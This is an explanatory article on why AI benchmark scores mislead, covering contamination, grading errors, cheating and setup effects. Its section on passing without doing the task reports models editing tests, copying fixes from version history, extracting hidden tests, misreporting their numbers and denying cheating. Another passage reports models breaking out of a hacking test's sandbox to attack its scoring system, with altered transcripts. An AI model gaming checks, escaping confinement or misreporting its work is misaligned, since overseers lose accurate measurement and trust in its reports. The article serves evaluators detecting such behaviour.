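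Adding pictures is probably the easiest change to make. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40%, although informal trials suggested that a person could finish in well under half an hour. But pictures make a wrong answer harder to interpret, because the model may have reasoned well about a part it misidentified in a photograph.

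Longer tasks can keep the simple grading, but each trial takes more time and computing, so the tester can run fewer tasks and repeat them fewer times. Length also does not guarantee difficulty. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to keep track of a lot of information at once, earlier models scored below 40%, but Claude Mythos scored 80%. Epoch AI considers two other kinds of long task more promising: long runs of a strategy game, in which people improve as they play, and very large software projects, such as writing a compiler as efficient as the ones programmers use.

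Most real work has no short right answer, so a benchmark can resemble it more closely if the tasks don't have to be easy to grade. The tester then needs judges, who are slow and may disagree. Epoch AI suggests using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked models' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. But such an event happens once a year, and a tester can't ask its judges to mark another 20 trials of each model.

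The remaining option is to set tasks that no expert has managed, such as unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. The tester can't use the human check described above, because nobody knows in advance how hard the problems are or whether they can be solved. A problem also stops being useful once somebody publishes its solution, because later models may have been trained on it, and models have recently been solving well-known problems quickly. Optimisation tasks, such as speeding up a program, last longer because they can still measure improvement after a model passes the best human result, though a speed-up is hard to compare with a success rate on older benchmarks.

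A saturated benchmark is still the right one for some claims. A score near the ceiling on grade-school arithmetic problems is enough to show that models can do grade-school arithmetic, and replacing the problems with harder ones would test a different ability.

### How answers reach the model

Even well-chosen tasks lose their value if models train on them, which can happen by accident. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which includes public benchmarks and the papers, forum posts and code that discuss them. Every file in BIG-bench, an early collection of language-model tests, contains a distinctive string of characters so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) reports that BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's training data anyway.

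Contamination distorts a trend because benchmark tasks are more likely to be in the training data of later models. Suppose a model solves 50% of unfamiliar tasks and 90% of those in its training data. It scores 50% on a benchmark released after its training. Its successor is no more able, but 30% of the tasks are in its training data, so it scores 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90, or 62%. Contamination accounts for the entire 12-point gain. If the tester then switches to a clean benchmark, the gain disappears and progress seems to have stalled. The distortion may get worse as models grow. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 study of machine translation in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination.

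*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the defence each kind requires. Its main point is that keeping the tasks private stops only the most direct kind.

| How the answer reaches the model | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The task is in the training data | A public question, or a translation or rewording of it | Keep the tasks private |
| The source material is in the training data | A private medical question based on a published case report | Check the sources, and write questions that combine several |
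| The outcome is in the training data | A question asking the model to predict a discovery it has already read about | Ask about matters still unsettled when the training data ends |
| The pattern is in the training data | A new word problem on a familiar template | Change the names and numbers, or generate new versions |
| The model finds the answer during the trial | The correct repair, left in a project's version history | Block access, and read the record of what the model did |

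Whether a model finds the answers during a trial depends on the particular run, so the benchmark's makers cannot promise that it won't happen. Blocking access can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their closed environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the break-in had reached the answers, but an independent investigation concluded that the models were attacking the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so reading the transcripts would not have been enough.

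Whether earlier exposure to similar tasks counts as contamination depends on what the score is used to show. Someone who wants a model for routine programming may not care that it was trained on programs very similar to those in the benchmark. But that training would make the score misleading as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems.

### Testing for contamination

Early tests relied on the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. For GPT-4 this was September 2021. In 2023 several people noticed that GPT-4 did far worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, if they were published after that month. The newer problems might have been harder, so Roberts and colleagues collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often public code on GitHub mentioned each one. Among problems from before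 the cutoff, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 passed more test cases on those mentioned more often, even after allowing for difficulty. There was no such link among later problems. This is what one would expect if the models had trained on solutions from GitHub, and a general rise in difficulty would not explain it.

Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, whose problems no model could have seen. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k. People had found the new problems slightly easier, if anything, so difficulty was unlikely to be the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to drop more, though the relationship was loose. Leading models showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores, but the models had also learned to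 do the arithmetic.

Jain and colleagues labelled every LiveCodeBench problem with its publication date, so that testers can use only problems published after a model's training cutoff. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the problems that the contest site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none from that September. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Monthly scores vary because LeetCode publishes fewer than 20 suitable problems a month, but chance could not produce a fall from 60% to nearly zero. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models did not change drastically over the same months, which suggests that the problems had not become much harder. The falls appeared mainly on LeetCode and hardly at all on AtCoder, another contest site, so a model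 that shows no sign of contamination on one source of problems may still be contaminated on another.

More recent comparisons by date have given mixed results. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) tested models on puzzles from a weekly series and found no statistically significant difference between their results on puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). That does not rule out a modest effect. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) gave GPT-4o dated programming tasks in four languages. Its success rate fell from 52.0% before the cutoff to 32.8% after it in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, the rate stayed low and stable. If the later tasks had simply been harder, the rate would probably have fallen in all four languages, although it had less room to fall where it was already low.

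Models also show signs of memory on benchmarks for coding agents. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which models read only a bug report and had to name the faulty file. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects. The gap suggests that models remember something, which could be the particular repairs or the general layout of famous projects. The 53% figure also shows how much a model can guess from the report alone.

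The most detailed recent evidence comes from Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of its training, and 1% of the data from the first, for semantic duplicates of test questions. These are passages that pose the same problem in different words, or a more general problem that contains it. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and for 76% of the questions in a Codeforces test set. Developers usually remove contamination by searching for matching strings of text, but no single published filter the team tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

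Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on a mixture without MuSR questions. Withholding some of a benchmark's questions therefore doesn't fully protect it if the rest are public, because training on the public questions can also raise scores on the withheld ones.

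The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The team took the rate of four duplicates per question in every 10,000 examples from MBPP, and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. It is also unclear how narrow the improvement was. In a related experiment, duplicates of MuSR puzzles did not help on a second set of detective puzzles, but the model was close to guessing on that set, so a small gain would have been hard to see. Duplicates of MBPP problems did help on another coding benchmark, raising HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like the model learning to program. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is an illusion.

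Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on the benchmark. They can check whether it completes a question from the first few words, or assigns a higher probability to the original wording than to a paraphrase. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested such detectors on 25 downloadable models and found that they were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Detection is difficult partly because later stages of training can erase the statistical traces that some detectors need, as *Beyond the Black Box* notes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey comparing the methods, concludes that none covers every type of contamination. A positive result, such as a model reciting a repair word for word, can therefore be convincing, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

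Another approach is to look for benchmarks on which models do suspiciously well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for with their abilities on other benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant compared with the differences between random splits of the benchmarks. This is evidence against large-scale gaming of a few well-known tests, but the method would miss contamination that raised scores on both groups by a similar amount.

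### Private, fresh and rewritten tasks

A private set protects its tasks for as long as it stays private, but testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept some checked problems unused in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Outsiders have looked for faults in the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but they can't do this with a private set until it is published, so they have to trust whoever runs it. That trust is harder to justify if the owner also develops or sells models.

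Fresh tasks let anyone check the questions, and a model can't have trained on a problem that did not exist when its training data was collected. But somebody has to keep producing them. LiveCodeBench and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) take them from contests that happen anyway, and olympiad medallists annotate each problem in the latter. Current models still have few clean problems to be tested on. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, Anthropic's current models have a training data cutoff of June 2026, so a tester late in the year has only a few months of problems to use. LiveCodeBench grew by about 40 problems a month in its first year. Three months at that rate gives about 120 problems, and a score near 50% on them has a standard error of between 4 and 5 percentage points. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, but the latest are from April 2025,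 before that cutoff.

Cutoff dates can also be missing or ambiguous. *Beyond Passing Tests* found none stated by DeepSeek, Moonshot or the developers of the Qwen models in the sources it examined. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a cutoff of September 2025 for its main training data and May 2026 for the data used to refine it. It is safer to count only tasks published after the model's release and to keep the model off the web during the trial.

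Rewriting old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. A program can change the names and numbers in a thousand word problems within seconds. Angulo and colleagues advise testers to choose the kinds of change before scoring anything, then run each model on both the original and the altered tasks and report the difference with its uncertainty. A clear drop suggests that the model relied on familiar wording or patterns, but it is not proof, because a change can also make a task harder, as larger numbers often do. Rewritten tasks also cover only a small part of the population of tasks, since every new version requires the same method. A model that has seen the original may well do better on the reworded problem too, because practice on a reworded problem helps with the original.

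These defences work better together. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance, so that readers can see whether a gain carries over. Angulo and colleagues offer a form for recording which kinds of contamination a tester has controlled, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. None of the 41 documents they had coded dealt with all five kinds. The two people who coded them often disagreed, so the more detailed figures are unreliable.

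Replacing tasks makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a tester writes 100 new tasks every month. Model A scores 50% in January, and a new model B scores 58% in February. B may be better, or February's tasks may have been easier. If the tester also runs A on February's tasks and A scores 45%, those tasks were probably harder, and B leads by 13 points instead of 8. Running old models on new tasks is the best way to keep scores comparable, but testers can't do this once a developer withdraws the old model.

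The alternative is to carry some tasks over, say 40 of the 100, and compare the models on those. A score near 50% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, so one month's comparison will be rough. The old tasks also have more time to leak into training data. The tester can check for leaks by comparing each model's score on the old tasks with its score on the new ones. If recent models do much better on the old tasks, and earlier models do not, the old tasks have probably leaked and the tester should retire them.

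## Grading the answers

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, and a model answers 90% of the tasks correctly. The model's correct answers add 85.5 percentage points to its measured success rate and its wrong answers add 0.2, for a total of 85.7%. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that got everything wrong would score 2%.

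In general, let p be the true success rate, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured rate is m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, so a tester who knows r and a can calculate p = (m − a) / (1 − r − a). If r and a are the same for two models, the gap between their scores shrinks, here to 93% of its true size, but the better model still scores higher. The order can change if the grader makes more mistakes with one model's answers than with the other's.

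Evaluators can estimate these errors by checking a sample of accepted answers and a sample of rejected ones by hand. In the example above, the grader would reject 45 correct answers and 98 wrong ones out of 1,000, so nearly a third of the recorded failures would be grading errors. If the model were right only half the time, that share would be about 5%. Grading errors therefore make up a larger share of recorded failures as models improve.

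Suppose the tester reads 100 of the rejected answers and finds that 31 were correct, then reads 100 of the accepted ones and finds no mistakes. The corrected success rate is the 85.7% that were accepted plus 31% of the 14.3% that were rejected, or 90.1%. This could still be too high, because finding no mistakes in 100 accepted answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, which would lower the success rate by as much as 2.6 points. The tester should repeat this check for every model, and whoever reads the answers should not know which model wrote them or what the grader decided.

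### Five ways to grade

| Grader | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | What to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Lucky guesses and right answers from faulty reasoning | Right answers in another form, such as 0.5 for 1/2 | The form of rejected answers, and the reasoning behind some accepted ones |
| Unit tests | Code that fails in cases the tests leave out | Working code that lacks a detail the tests assume | Accepted code, with extra tests; rejected code, against the task description |
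| Formal proof checker | Valid proofs of a statement that differs from the intended one | Sound arguments with a slip in the formal code | Each formal statement, against the original problem; some rejected proofs |
| Rubric applied by people | Polished work with errors the reviewer misses | Sound work that isn't to the reviewer's taste | The same work, with a second reviewer |
| Rubric applied by a model | Confident but wrong answers, and text that manipulates the judge | Correct answers that look unlike the model solution | Accepted and rejected work, with human reviewers |

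Exact-answer graders are cheap, and most of their wrong rejections are easy to fix once someone has read them. For example, Jo's scorer for the car-wash question at first gave every prompt zero.

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a special language. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the main risk is in translating the problem into that language. If the translator leaves out a condition, the problem may become trivial. A mathematician has to check each translation only once, however many models attempt the problem. A model can still fail because it writes formal code badly, even if its mathematics is sound.

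A rubric is a list of criteria for judging work that has no single right answer. *AgentTime* (2026) describes the rubric of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, as a weighted set of pass/fail checks. Splitting a judgement into small checks makes it easier to see where two reviewers disagree.

A model judge makes it affordable to apply a rubric to thousands of trials, and its scores can be fairly consistent. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) had a model score records of agents' work twice on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median difference was 0.04. With a different judge model it was 0.08. But a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) cites evidence that a single token can fool a model judge, and it uses models only to help write graders, not to score answers.

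### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has the best-documented grader errors, even though engineers had screened its tasks for unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 trials per task. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

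In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description did not mention. One task concerns pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which ignored some of the information in a program when it drew diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, one code change in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

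Tests like these favour a model that was trained on the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it concluded that improvements increasingly reflected contamination instead of better programming.

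Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, had accepted every original repair. The roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty are already 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. An accepted repair shows that somebody could fix the problem, but not that the description contains everything needed to pass the tests.

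OpenAI's audit was also better suited to finding tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code, because it started from tasks that a model had often failed. Dong and colleagues looked for bad code that had been accepted, using stricter tests from another project. Among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, these tests rejected a median of 17.7% of the repairs that had passed, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2%. The stricter tests may sometimes be wrong, but the differences between agents were larger than chance would explain. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so grading errors were large enough to affect their order.

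Models can help find faulty tests, though they seem to miss many that are too lenient. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents supervised by humans marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 34.1%. The two groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

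Even sound tests check only some of what a software project needs. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

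This study was small, its projects had unusually high standards, and its reviewers did not work on those projects. METR's next study (METR, 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five models, covering 95 tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from people and which from AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. They were working without some of their usual tools, and whether code is good enough is partly a matter of opinion.

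To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Dividing by 0.68 is the same as using the formula above with r = 0.32 and a = 0, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the real gap is larger, but it could also be smaller because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and judged them more leniently.

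Some of the rejected changes broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, so they should not have passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written, which is evidence against the claim that a model can do a maintainer's job but not against the claim that it can repair bugs. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems.

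METR's study gives strong evidence that test scores overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but little evidence about whether they exaggerated the rate of progress. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

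METR also had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change in only 1 of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely, while METR's sample was small and not random.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can sometimes get a passing grade without doing the work. It might edit the tests, write a passing mark into the file where the grader stores its results, or find and copy the official solution. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Graders usually check only the final result, so these trials count as successes unless somebody reviews how the agent got there.

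*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 passing trials. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in at least one passing trial on 24% of the tasks it passed. The share rose to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Models often cheated by reading the correct fix in the project's version history. The models ran with different tools and network access, so these figures don't measure their inclination to cheat under equal conditions.

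Changes in how much models cheat can distort a trend in either direction. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Most of the drop in passes therefore came from the newer model no longer passing tasks by cheating.

In June 2026, METR (2026) encountered a more extreme case when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The model had put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the trials with cheating as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from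 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Testers need to review trials before they publish a score, since telling models not to cheat is not enough. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, judges found cheating in 57.1% of their verdicts, and a warning in the prompt reduced the rate by only about six percentage points. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

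Reviewers also cannot rely on a model's summary of its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes trials in which the code showed that Claude Fable 5.2 had used different numbers from the ones it reported. A grader had flagged these trials as cheating, but the flags looked like mistakes when peralice first skimmed the trials. In one test environment, telling the model that it was taking part in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, so a low rate during testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

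The tester should write down what counts as cheating before the review. The rules in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) forbid an agent from looking up the benchmark's published solutions, but let it read a library's documentation and then write its own code. A model can read every trial and flag suspicious ones for people to check. *OWE-Bench* (2026) does this, counts a trial as an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands show that it intended to, and lists borderline cases separately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar process, in which models and keyword searches flag trials and several people check them.

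These reviews also contain errors. The judge model in *Open-Endedness Bench* flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had judged to be cheating. The record of the run it missed lacked the crucial script. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 trials and disagreed in five about whether the pass was legitimate. The team's automatic judges matched the two labellers in all 31 trials where the labellers had agreed on a more detailed label, but those trials were probably easier. People should also read a random sample of the passes that a judge model does not flag, because otherwise nobody will know how much it misses.

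If the review finds a loophole, the tester should close it and run new trials. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a solution and found that the same information was still accessible by another. Replaying the original trick would not have revealed the second route.

### Credit beyond a pass

A grader that only passes or fails an answer loses information even when it makes no mistakes. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs for agents to do from a command line, is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, checks whether that is below a limit, and discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work this way, and they reran 13 of them with the measurements saved. On a task about speeding up financial calculations, three models passed every trial. Claude Opus 5 made the program 10.9 times as fast in its median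 trial, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference solution.

The paper analyses results from eight benchmarks and sorts the leading agents into tiers, each made up of agents that the benchmark can't reliably distinguish. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents were all in one tier, with only 3.6 points between first and tenth. Five of the benchmarks had published results more detailed than pass or fail, or enough information to award partial credit, so Dong and colleagues could score the same trials in several ways.

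| Benchmark | Trials that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit above it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster code in real projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
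| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

The tiers cover the top ten models, except on SWE-fficiency, which had only seven models. Giving credit for results better than the reference helped on the two benchmarks where models beat it most often. It made no difference on SWE-fficiency and made the ranking slightly less clear on MLE-bench, where pass/fail grading already worked well.

The proposed score is 0 for a result no better than a chosen baseline and 1 for a result as good as the reference, which is usually an expert's solution. The scale is logarithmic between these points and above 1. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert gets it down to 20. If a model's version takes t seconds, its score is log(80/t) / log(80/20). A time of 40 seconds scores 0.5, 20 seconds scores 1 and 5 seconds scores 2. The maximum score is 3, reached at 1.25 seconds. A program that gives wrong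 results scores 0 however fast it is. The final score is the average over all tasks.

On this scale, each halving of the time earns the same credit. If credit rose in direct proportion to the improvement, a few tasks with very large improvements would dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total under proportional scoring, compared with 11% under logarithmic scoring. The maximum of 3 also limits how much one result can contribute.

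A simpler remedy is to keep pass/fail grading and raise the standard, but this makes long-term progress hard to follow. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the winner of each ALE-Bench contest, they could separate the newer models somewhat better, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. The graded score separated models in both the older and newer groups. This is the most useful result for measuring a trend, though it comes from one benchmark of 40 tasks, and some release dates were estimates.

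Pass/fail is still easier to understand. "The model solved 60% of the tasks" has a clear meaning, while an average graded score of 1 could come from a model that matches the expert every time or from one that scores 3 on a third of the tasks and fails the rest. Someone who needs working code would much prefer the first model. Pass/fail also suits the many tasks with nothing further to measure. In a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues found none whose tests compared a quantity with a limit. A graded score also gives agents more to gain from cheating, so it needs an equally careful check that each result is valid.

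Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the share of valid results first, then the graded score, and reporting cost separately. For tasks that produce a speed or some other quantity, the tester should at least save the measurement. Doing so took one or two extra lines of code per task in the Terminal-Bench rerun. The tester can then report a pass rate now and compute a graded score from the same trials later, if the leading models all start to pass.

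## Running every model under comparable conditions

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, the research group that runs the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the CORE-Bench tasks. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how, about a week later, the group confirmed that the same model solved 78% in a different harness. A score depends on both the model and its setup, which includes the prompt, the harness and its tools, the reasoning setting, the limits on tokens and time, and the computers that run the trials. A change in any part of the setup can be mistaken for a change in the model.

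### Prompt wording and format

In the best-known demonstration of the effect of wording, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answer to each question. This raised an early OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Small variations on the sentence also mattered. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports 57.5% on MultiArith for "Let's think" alone and 82.0% for a longer sentence that a search program found.

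Prompts like this can distort a trend. Suppose a later model reasons without being told to and solves every problem in MultiArith. Its lead over the 2022 model is 82 points if both get the bare question, but 18 points if both get the best of these prompts. The instruction has little effect on the scores of models that already reason before answering. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked each of 198 difficult science questions 25 times. Telling models to think step by step raised two reasoning models' scores by about 3 points, lowered another's by about 3, and made all three take 20% to 80% longer.

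Layout can matter as much as wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats was typically 7.5 points, and in one case a model's accuracy moved by 76 points. Using one format for every model did not make comparisons fair, because a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. In 14% of cases where one Llama model beat another by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in a different format. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats.

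Some of this sensitivity came from how the answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, one model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual automatic scoring. When another model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. Different prompts also ranked four open models more consistently, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 would mean the same order every time).

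Better grading does not remove the problem entirely. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or stray spaces. The most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus's score by only 0.4 points. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but that count includes swaps between models with almost equal scores, and each test ran only once. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions lowered scores but left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

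On well-written questions, the prompt is now a fairly small source of error for models that reason. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that an open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on 198 science questions under various prompts and temperatures, which is about as much as scores vary between repeated runs with one prompt. A series that includes older models needs more care, so the tester can give every model the same three or four prompts and report the average and the range.

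### Harnesses and tools

METR normally measures time horizons in two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals to choose which one to carry out. Critics suspected that models would do much better in the products that programmers use. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then recalculating the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

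METR also read trials in which the products had done much worse than its own harnesses. In some, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected the scores. This search could only have helped the products, which strengthens the finding that they did not beat METR's harnesses. One likely reason for that result is that the products' designers expected a person to check the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

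A larger experiment had similar results. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each harness scored highest with two of the models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

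But the harness mattered a lot for some models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, though not on the larger set. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether trials succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Yet one model scored about 6 to 7 points lower in one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, between 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

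The 36-point gap on CORE-Bench is the hardest to reconcile with the small average effects. HAL compared Claude Code with its own harness, CORE-Agent, whereas Liu and Han compared three widely used harnesses. HAL does not establish the cause of the gap, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Testers who build their own harness should check it against at least one popular harness before trusting it.

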